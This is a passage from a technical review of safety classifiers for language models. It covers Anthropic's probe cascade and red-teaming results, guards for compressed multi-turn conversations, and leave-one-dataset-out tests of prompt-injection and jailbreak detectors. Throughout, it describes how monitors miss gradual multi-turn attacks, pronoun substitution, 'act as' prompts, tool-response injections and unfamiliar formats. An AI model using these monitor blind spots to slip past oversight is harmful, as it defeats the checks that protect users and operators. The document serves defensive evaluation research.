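The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from updating the large classifier. With a newer model and more efficient software, the updated classifier alone used a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The cascade therefore accounts for a further factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 implied by the rounded compute figures in the formula.

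Attacks missed by the first stage of a cascade never reach the second. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. In red-teaming, the cascade's vulnerability rate was almost the same as the single classifier's, and no participant in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty program that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

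### Combining a probe with the classifier

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations at each token and requires very little computation. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

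Training a probe to score unfinished replies is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score on the opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, s runs over all the scored positions in the exchange, and τ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score without much penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is costly. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering a block.

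On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe nearly matched the larger external classifier at stopping attacks, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and that classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. The team chose the best averaging weights on the same data it used for testing, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

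In the production system, the probe scores every exchange as Claude writes and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The classifier therefore can't simply overrule the probe. With an invented blocking threshold of 1, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2 give 0.75, and the reply continues. If the classifier's score is 0, the total is 1.65 and the system blocks the reply. (Sharing one threshold across different formats raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

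The reported 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier. Relative to the original pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. The production system also uses about an eighth of the cascade's compute. Its first stage needs almost no compute, which removes 77% of the cascade's total, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% nearly halves the rest. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% compute overhead if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

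#### Refusals and red-teaming

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system ran in "shadow" mode, scoring the traffic without affecting it. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if measured from the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. But the newer version of the input and output pair refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop came from changes other than joining the two checks. The production system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier did alone.

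Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. With only one such vulnerability found, the underlying rate of discovery is very uncertain. Hours of human red-teaming are also becoming a less demanding test. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company has built an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined.

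### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later safeguards cover more subjects and block more on purpose, so the 0.05% figure does not describe them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 have a wide "safety margin", so they block many requests that are probably harmless. Early usage data reported by SecurityWeek showed that at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to a weaker model. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026.

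Anthropic has also extended the context from one exchange to the whole conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude itself assesses a conversation after each reply. As with the probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any misuse that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is useful for finding patterns of misuse but can't block that reply.

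## Defensive M2S: training on one conversation layout against training on three

A separate classifier that reads a whole conversation may have to process thousands of tokens. Shortening the conversation first reduces this computation, and Kim (2026) tried it with three guard models in *Defensive M2S*. Kim also compared guards trained on a single text layout with guards trained on three layouts together, and found lower recall after mixed training in every case. This tests the effect of format more directly than WildGuard does, because only the layout of the conversations changes. But most of the reported drop in recall comes from a few results that have other possible explanations.

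### The experiment

M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn") deletes the assistant's replies from a conversation and puts the user's messages into one block of text, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list, or a short Python function that stores each message in a variable. Researchers first used these layouts to pack a long jailbreak into one prompt. Kim's experiment uses them only to present conversations to a classifier.

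Kim fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter guards: Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and Qwen3Guard. The training set had 385 unsafe and 394 safe conversations, all with at least eight user messages. Each guard had five versions, one trained on full conversations with replies, three on one layout each, and one on all three layouts. Kim trained every version three times with different random seeds.

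The main test was SafeDialBench. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, describe how annotators played users trying to get unsafe content out of a chatbot over 3 to 10 turns. Kim used 2,037 of these dialogues, which matches the size of the English part. (The two papers list different harm categories for them. Kim's list includes sexual content, for example, while Cao and colleagues' includes fairness and privacy.)

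The table gives recall in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over three runs. The last column is the pooling gain, in points.

| Guard | Layout | One layout | All three layouts | Pooling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Bullets | 93.8 ± 1.7 | 31.4 ± 7.9 | −62.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Numbers | 33.6 ± 2.7 | 30.2 ± 9.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Code | 30.6 ± 4.1 | 27.2 ± 6.0 | −3.4 |
| Nemotron | Bullets | 67.6 ± 23.8 | 40.3 ± 43.5 | −27.3 |
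| Nemotron | Numbers | 87.8 ± 8.7 | 37.8 ± 39.7 | −50.0 |
| Nemotron | Code | 82.9 ± 4.3 | 43.2 ± 30.6 | −39.7 |
| Llama Guard | Bullets | 24.1 ± 5.3 | 23.5 ± 2.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama Guard | Numbers | 24.5 ± 4.8 | 24.1 ± 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama Guard | Code | 17.2 ± 1.2 | 16.9 ± 3.0 | −0.3 |

### Is one layout really better?

Kim concludes that training on one layout is better, and suggests that a consistent format gives a stronger learning signal. Guards trained on three layouts scored lower in all nine comparisons, by an average of 21 points. However, Qwen3Guard's result on bullets and Nemotron's three results account for 96% of the total drop. The other five drops average 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. The nine results also aren't independent, because the same mixed-trained guards produced the scores on all three layouts.

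Llama Guard's results are weak evidence on whether mixed training hurts detection. The model missed at least three quarters of the attacks after any training on compressed conversations, so mixed training had little room to make it worse.

#### The Nemotron runs

Kim doesn't report the mixed-training runs separately, but the averages and standard deviations limit the possible scores. Three percentages with a mean of 40.3 and a standard deviation of 43.5 must include one between about 86 and 91 and two below about 35. So on bulleted lists, one Nemotron guard trained on mixed layouts did about as well as the best guard trained on bullets alone (90.1%), while the other two did badly.

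By the same calculation, the best mixed run scored 79% to 84% on numbered lists, within the range of the single-layout runs. On code, even the best mixed run scored slightly below the worst single-layout run. Probably one mixed training run mostly worked and two mostly failed. With so few runs, Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variation, gives p-values above 0.1 for all three layouts.

If mixed training makes failed runs more common, that is a drawback. But Nemotron was also unstable when trained on bullets alone, with recall of 43%, 90% and 70% in its three runs.

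#### The Qwen3Guard result on bullets

Chance variation between runs can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop from 93.8% to 31.4%, but the 93.8% is the outlier. Qwen3Guard's other five scores in the table are all between 27% and 34%, including the one for training on numbered lists alone. It would be surprising if replacing "1." with a hyphen in the training data made the guard detect nearly three times as many attacks.

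Kim also used different seeds for the high score (1, 2 and 3) than for the other single-layout results (42, 123 and 456), without giving a reason. Lucky seeds probably don't explain the score, since all three runs scored above 92%. But if Kim ran this version separately, some other setting may have changed too. Rerunning it with seeds 42, 123 and 456 would be an easy check.

#### Recall without false positives

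The annotators wrote every SafeDialBench dialogue as an attack, so the test has no safe conversations and can't measure false positives.

The gap between 34% and 94% could therefore come from how readily the guard flags anything. Suppose a guard's scores for safe and unsafe conversations form two bell curves of equal width, 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.86. With no change in its ability to tell the two kinds apart, this guard could have 34% recall and flag 3% of safe conversations at a strict threshold, or have 94% recall and flag about half of them at a loose one.

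Fine-tuning can shift a guard's threshold in this way because Kim counts a conversation as flagged whenever the guard's output contains the word "unsafe", and makes no adjustment afterwards. Mixed training may have made Qwen3Guard worse at recognizing attacks, or less likely to output "unsafe" in general. Testing each version on safe conversations in the same layouts would distinguish the two.

#### How many examples each layout had

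Kim doesn't report how many examples of each layout the mixed training set contained. If each of the 779 conversations appeared in only one layout, a mixed-trained guard had on average about 260 examples per layout, a third of what a single-layout guard had, which could explain part of any drop.

If each conversation appeared in all three layouts, the mixed set had 2,337 examples. Each layout then had as many examples as in single-layout training, but over three passes through the data the guard trained on each conversation nine times instead of three. This gives it more opportunity to memorize individual conversations. A fair comparison would match both the number of examples per layout and the total number of training steps.

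The experiment also doesn't show whether attack detection transfers between layouts, because Kim tested each single-layout guard only on its own layout. Testing the bullet-trained Qwen3Guard on numbered lists would be especially informative. If its recall stayed near 94%, the low score of the guard trained on numbered lists would have to come from something in that guard's training other than the layout.

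Even if pooling the layouts really does hurt performance, that isn't a reason to run separate classifiers for bulleted and numbered lists, because an operator can convert every conversation to one layout before classification. Prompts and agent trajectories can't be converted to a single format this way because they contain different information. But the result may not carry over to pooling formats like these. Pham and colleagues report the opposite, with higher F1 on unseen formats after training on matched versions of the same cases.

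### The smaller test

Kim also ran a test that includes safe conversations, with 102 attacks and 93 harmless ones. Llama Guard was trained separately on each of the three layouts, and each version had 98% recall, missing two attacks. The versions trained on the list layouts each wrongly flagged one harmless conversation, and the version trained on the code layout flagged two. The choice of layout made almost no difference on this test, but Kim reports no mixed-training results for it.

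The same guard, with the same training, caught only 17% to 25% of attacks in SafeDialBench, so changing the test set mattered far more than changing the layout. The smaller test seems closer to the training data, which contained only long conversations. Bulleted conversations in that test average 284 tokens, compared with 175 in SafeDialBench.

SafeDialBench also defines harm broadly. Cao and colleagues count rude language, hurtful satire and mockery of religion as aggression, and many guards have no rule against these. Some of Llama Guard's misses may therefore result from a different definition of what is unsafe.

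High scores on small conversation tests can also come from shortcuts. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in CoSafe, a public set of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one. A classifier that only counted messages would get a perfect AUC of 1. Kim's training data may contain a different shortcut. Its unsafe conversations come from attack collections and its safe ones from the HH-RLHF chat collection, so a guard could learn to recognize the source instead of the harm.

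Mishra and colleagues also show that an easy test can hide differences between guards. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC of about 1 on the study's synthetic conversations. On human-written attacks, with conversation length held constant, Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.997 and Llama Guard 3's was 0.695.

### What compression saves

Compressing conversations into bulleted lists cut Qwen3Guard's average input by about 95%, from 3,231 tokens to 173. The code layout used about 110 more tokens than the list layouts and gave lower recall for two of the three guards.

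Kim also reports that compression cuts training tokens by a factor of 93, from 15.7 million to 169,000. That figure depends on an expensive alternative, in which a language model first writes new replies for every conversation and the guard then trains on each conversation cut off after one turn, after two turns, and so on. If a conversation has n turns, and U and R are the average lengths of a user message and a reply, this second step takes

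n(n + 1)/2 × (U + R)

tokens, while the compressed version takes about nU. The first expression grows with the square of n because early turns appear again in every longer version. Training once on each full conversation would take only n(U + R) tokens. By a rough calculation from Kim's totals, that is about nine times as many as the compressed version. The training data also came largely from sources that already include replies, such as HH-RLHF, so an operator might not need to write new ones.

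The effect of compression on recall varied by guard. The full-conversation version of Llama Guard had 75.1% recall, three times its best compressed score. Nemotron's recall fell from 99.0% with full conversations to 87.8% with its best compressed layout. Only Qwen3Guard's recall improved with compression, from 54.9% to 93.8%.

Qwen3Guard's baseline score is doubtful, though. Its full-conversation version scored exactly 54.9% with all three seeds, which is very unlikely if Kim trained it three times. The score may belong to the original Qwen3Guard. If so, Kim's scoring rule would count its "controversial" answers as misses.

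Kim also states that the best compressed guard does not differ significantly from the best full-conversation guard, Nemotron (p = 0.12). The same kind of test on the published scores for individual runs gives a p-value of about 0.03. More importantly, the compressed guard missed 6.2% of attacks and Nemotron missed 1.0%, but these miss rates are not enough to choose between the guards without false positive rates.

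### What is lost without the replies

Kim argues for dropping the main model's replies because attackers express their intent mostly in their own messages. Kim acknowledges that the guard then can't detect when the main model starts to comply.

Some user messages also make little sense alone. SafeDialBench annotators wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, and one of their attack methods replaces harmful terms with pronouns. If a user asks for "more detail on the second one", a guard that isn't given the chatbot's replies can't identify what the user is asking about.

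In other cases the reply alone determines the label. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard for AI companion apps, trained on pairs of conversation excerpts. The safe excerpt stops just before the companion's first unsafe reply, and the unsafe one continues through it. If the companion's replies were deleted, the two excerpts would differ by at most one user message, which might be harmless.

The chatbot's replies also affect SafeDialBench scores. Annotators ended some dialogues when the chatbot had firmly refused, yet Kim's recall figures treat every dialogue as unsafe. A guard that labels such a dialogue safe because of the refusal may be correct under its own rules, but its recall falls. The recall figures could therefore make full-conversation guards look worse than they are.

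*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking questions. The same questions can be safe if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it gives working details. The researchers tested monitors with and without access to the replies. A miss in the table is a harmful dialogue that the monitor failed to block before the user had enough information to cause harm.

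| Monitor | Reads | Harmful dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | User messages | 41% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | Full dialogue | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | User messages | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | Full dialogue | 71% | 25% |

When the monitors also read the replies, GPT-5.2 blocked fewer dialogues, both harmful and harmless, and Qwen3-4B blocked more of both. Neither model clearly got better at separating the two. The monitors' instructions also differed, so the replies may not be the only cause. Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on full dialogues, with labels marking the turn at which a dialogue became dangerous. The trained model missed 18% of harmful dialogues and blocked 17% of harmless ones, much better than any row in the table. The researchers didn't train a version on user messages alone, so the result doesn't show how much the replies contributed.

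A summary can shorten a conversation while keeping some of what the replies said. When given summaries instead of full dialogues, Qwen3Guard missed 82% of harmful dialogues rather than 79%, and blocked 17% of harmless ones rather than 14%. Llama Guard missed at least 99% of harmful dialogues with either input.

A more selective summary can keep the facts that the label depends on. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard for phone-operating agents that reads a short record of the task and its progress instead of the full history. One test used 35 pairs of identical actions, and the user had authorized only one action in each pair. The guard judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the complete record, but in only 7 without the part describing the task. Replacing that part with a free-form summary also made the guard less accurate and its outputs 60% longer.

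## Eighteen attack datasets in one pool: what happens when one is left out

Kim varied the layout of conversations but kept their sources fixed. Most pooled classifiers combine public datasets from many sources, and an operator needs to know how they will do on traffic from a source outside the pool. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, leaving out one at a time. Detection got much worse on many of the datasets left out. But the datasets differ in source, kind of attack and format, so other experiments are needed to work out which difference caused the drop.

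### The pool and the procedure

The pool holds about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. Fomin sorts the attacks into four families: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and extraction attacks, which try to make a model reveal hidden information such as a password.

| Group | Datasets | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 920 | Direct requests for harmful help |
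| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 3,244 | Role-play and multilingual jailbreaks |
| Indirect injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 26,052 | Instructions hidden in emails, code, tables and tool outputs |
| Extraction attacks | Mosscap, Gandalf | 10,114 | Attempts to get a secret password |
| Mixed | Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, Deepset | 23,782 | Several kinds of attack, plus harmless prompts |
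| Harmless | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | about 40,900 | Office emails and ordinary instructions |

Gandalf has only 114 items and uses the same system prompt as Mosscap, so Fomin merged the two, which leaves 17 datasets to test.

The main classifier is a linear probe. Llama 3.1 8B processes an item, and the probe takes as input the 4,096 activations from the model's last layer at the end of the final message. The probe labels an item malicious if the predicted probability is above 0.5.

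In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the whole pool at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so most test items had hundreds or thousands of others from the same dataset in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes them. For a dataset Dᵢ, the score is

LODO(i) = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is a metric such as accuracy. The protocol is standard in research on domain generalization, which tries to make models work in settings absent from their training data. Fomin applied it to attack detection.

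Leaving one dataset out measures transfer from the pool to a new dataset. It doesn't measure how much pooling helps, which would require a classifier trained on each dataset alone. Such a classifier can't be trained for 11 of the 17 datasets, because they contain only attacks or only harmless text.

### The drop in AUC

| Model the probe reads | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
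|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.)

High scores in cross-validation were almost guaranteed, because an item's source often reveals its label. A classifier that received only the name of each item's dataset, and used the share of attacks in that dataset as its score, would have an AUC of 0.97 and be right on 90% of items, calculated from the sizes and proportions Fomin lists. An AUC of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects attacks. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items.

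The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 classifiers, so it often compares an attack scored by one classifier with a harmless item scored by another. The two classifiers may not use the same scale, which could make transfer look worse than it is. But Fomin picked the layer for each model by its accuracy in the leave-one-out tests, which makes transfer look slightly better.

A small neural network, a more flexible classifier using the same Llama activations, had an AUC of 0.841 with the dataset left out, well below the linear probe's.

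### Large differences between datasets

Six datasets come with official test sets, which show how the probe does when the rest of the dataset is in its training pool.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
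| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The gaps range from 1 to 25 points. A small gap doesn't always mean the probe did well on the dataset that was left out. Deepset's gap is only 2.5 points, but the probe did poorly on it even after training on items from the same source.

When Enron, a collection of ordinary office emails, was left out of the pool, the probe flagged 17% of its emails as attacks. Most other emails in the pool come from LLMail, where every item is an attack, and BIPIA, where 95% are. Without Enron, looking like an email becomes a good predictor of an attack, which is probably why the false positives rose.

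Fomin argues that datasets with only one label aren't responsible for the gap, since it averages 12.5 points on five datasets that have both. But the classifiers tested on those five had still trained on a pool full of single-label datasets, so they had the same opportunity to learn shortcuts. (Fomin also gives a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included. The main probe was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA, so its average gap could be 21 points at most.)

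#### InjecAgent

The results on InjecAgent vary the most between models. With this dataset left out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, the probe on Gemma caught all of them, and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on the last layer caught 64.8% and one on a middle layer caught 28.7%.

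In an InjecAgent item, a user makes a harmless request, the model calls a tool, and the tool's response contains an instruction from the attacker. InjecAgent is the only one of the 18 datasets built from tool responses, so leaving it out also removes that format from training. It contains no harmless items, so a probe that flagged every tool response would score 100%, and one that flagged none would score 0%. The scores of 98.9% and 0% may therefore reflect how each probe reacted to an unfamiliar format more than whether it detected the injection. Running the probes on the same conversations with the attacker's instruction removed would settle this.

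BIPIA includes some harmless items, and the probe could barely tell them from the attacks (AUC 0.655). If the scores for attacks and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUC that catches 63% of attacks also flags about 40% of harmless items.

Accuracy also depends on the layer and token position from which the probe takes its activations. On BIPIA, accuracy was 63.1% with activations from Llama's last layer but 7.4% with those from layer 19. On LLMail, it fell from 71.4% to 29.1% when the probe took its activations four tokens later. No single setting was best for every dataset, and an operator can't tune the setting for a source that hasn't appeared yet.

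### Did the probe learn to recognize datasets?

The activations contain enough information to identify which dataset an item came from. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the last layer's activations and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable concept. The attack probe could therefore have used the source dataset as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it did.

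#### Coefficient retention

To look for features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin trained an attack classifier on the autoencoder's features and checked how the weight on each one changed when a dataset was missing. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the feature's weight with all datasets in training and wⱼ(−i) is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full pool, 3.8 without Enron, 3.6 without BIPIA and 0.4 without Jayavibhav. The lowest ratio is 0.4/4.0, so its retention is 0.1, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on Jayavibhav.

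Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). The Llama share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless text, so a simple check for features that separate the two classes would not have caught them.

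Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, however. Six of the 14 depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the pool's password-extraction attacks. Without Mosscap, a feature that correctly recognized attempts to extract a password would lose most of its weight, and so would one that responded to Mosscap's formatting, so retention can't be used to tell them apart.

Fomin also multiplies each feature's contribution to a verdict by its retention, to explain more reliably why the classifier flagged a prompt. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of prompts, but Fomin did not test whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

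#### Removing the shortcuts

If these features caused the poor transfer, removing them should help. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC over the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. The test is weak evidence either way, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features and others could easily have played the same role. The abstract of the first version of *When Benchmarks Lie* partly attributed classifiers' failure to generalize to shortcuts. In the revised version, Fomin explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

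In a separate test, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset before training the attack probe. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, though transfer should have improved if these directions carried only irrelevant information about the source. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points. The probe also had 9.2% of its weight in the dataset-identifying directions, compared with an expected 0.4% for random ones. So information about the source partly overlaps with information about the attack.

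### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe depend less on individual datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalize activations from which a second network can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weight items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight items by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
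| Give each family of attacks equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless items | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap, but the changes appear to be in accuracy, while the gap is in AUC. Even so, none is large enough to suggest a solution. The tests were also not exhaustive. The sixth remedy changed almost nothing because the main probe already balanced the two classes, and the first gave unstable results, with BIPIA gaining 13 points and Mosscap losing 9.

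All seven reuse the same data, whereas *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) added new examples. Shire and Kim trained text classifiers to detect prompt injections and tested them on harmless prompts about security, some written for the study and others taken from public collections. A classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, wrongly flagged 48% of the purpose-written prompts and 31% of the public ones. After training with 419 extra harmless examples in the purpose-written style, it flagged 0.1% of the purpose-written prompts but still 31% of the public ones. Changing the number of extra examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference to how many public prompts it flagged.

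So new data can fix false positives on text that resembles it but barely reduce them on other text. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resemble the public prompts, which would be the obvious next step for an operator with access to real traffic.

### Existing guards by attack family

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three existing options: Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta text classifier (86 million parameters) for jailbreaks and injections; Llama Guard 3; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, instructed to label each item safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of attacks each one caught, then the share the probe caught at a threshold with the same false positive rate on harmless datasets.

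| System | False positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Tool-based injections | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
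| Prompted Llama | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

No system is best on every family. Llama Guard caught nearly all harmful requests, which it was built to catch, but just over a quarter of indirect injections. The probe did better than Llama Guard and the prompted model on every family except harmful requests. Fomin states in the introduction that the probe also beats Prompt Guard on indirect injections at equal false positive rates, but in the table Prompt Guard caught 37.3% and the probe 20.5%.

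Prompt Guard scored perfectly on extraction attacks, but it may have reacted to the system prompt instead of the attacks. All of these items contain the same system prompt, which gives a password and forbids the model to reveal it "under any circumstances", and Fomin passed it to Prompt Guard along with the user's message. Two other injection detectors in Fomin's study also scored 100% here. Testing this explanation would require harmless messages with the same system prompt, which the dataset lacks.

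The comparison also favors the probe because it trained on other datasets from the same collection, with the same definition of an attack, though never on the dataset it was tested on. Llama Guard was trained for a different goal. Shire and Kim likewise found that general guards missed many injections on their own benchmark. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%, and a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 caught 42%.

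#### Why two guards skipped the tool-based attacks

An agent's input usually includes tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the tools it can call and the arguments each one takes. Llama Guard's template accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, so it has no slot for a schema or a tool's response. Prompt Guard takes plain text in chunks of 512 tokens and doesn't process schemas either. Fomin therefore left both classifiers out of the InjecAgent test and describes this incompatibility as a limit of their architecture.

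That claim is too strong for Prompt Guard. Fomin gave the prompted Llama the tool information as readable text in the user's message. He could have given the same text to Prompt Guard in chunks, and to Llama Guard as a user message, though both might have scored poorly because neither template was designed for it. Jiang and colleagues fitted agent trajectories into Qwen3Guard's template in a similar way.

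#### The prompted model depends on its prompt

The prompted Llama's 7.1% on indirect injections was measured with one instruction. Fomin tried four versions of the instruction on a smaller set of indirect injections and harmless prompts. With the original, the model caught 11% of injections with 1.4% false positives. Adding three examples raised detection to 46% with 3.5% false positives, while the probe caught 68% at about the same false positive rate. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised detection to 93%, but it then flagged 19% of harmless prompts overall and 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

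### Leaving out whole families of attack

Removing one dataset can still leave similar attacks in the pool. In an appendix, Fomin removes whole groups of datasets, which is the closest the study comes to removing an input format.

| Group tested | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole group left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
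| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Detection drops sharply only for harmful requests. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so each helps the probe detect the other, even though together they make up less than 1% of the pool. Detection of jailbreaks barely changes, probably because the mixed datasets still contain many of them.

When all five harmless datasets were left out of the pool, its remaining harmless items, about 15,000, came from datasets that also contain attacks. The probe still flagged only 9.5% of the items in the five missing datasets. Its low false positive rate therefore can't have depended mainly on recognizing those five sources, which counts against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation.

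For indirect injections, leaving out the whole group removes almost every attack hidden in an email, document or tool response, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This isn't evidence of good transfer, because accuracy was already low with just one dataset left out. It suggests that BIPIA, InjecAgent and LLMail don't help much with each other. Detection on LLMail even rose by 9.9 points when the other two were missing. (The figures in this appendix seem to come from a separate run. The individual scores in the main results imply 67.7% for indirect injections with one dataset left out, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

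Training on a broad pool still seems better than training on one source. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of the same Llama model, using a single collection of harmful prompts. The probe caught 42% of AdvBench and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench and flagged 0.4% of Dolly, in each case with that dataset left out of training. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of classifier and the harmless data.

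### Dataset, attack or format?

When Fomin leaves out InjecAgent, the probe loses a source, a kind of attack and a format all at once. Three other studies change fewer things at a time.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a classifier on types of attack left out of training. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split of the data, and 75.5% accurate on a test where most attacks belonged to three types missing from training. New types of attack therefore seem to lower accuracy even when the format stays the same. But the prompts come from shared templates, and 70% of the random test items had the same first 50 characters as a training item, so this near-duplication probably explains some of the difference between the two scores.

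Shire and Kim separated the effects of a prompt's source and its structure, using the harmless security prompts from public collections. They marked prompts with a structure typical of attacks, such as "act as" followed by a role. The DeBERTa classifier flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the rest. Within one part of a single collection, where the source is constant, the figures were 63% and 38%. Structure had the larger effect, but source still mattered after they controlled for structure.

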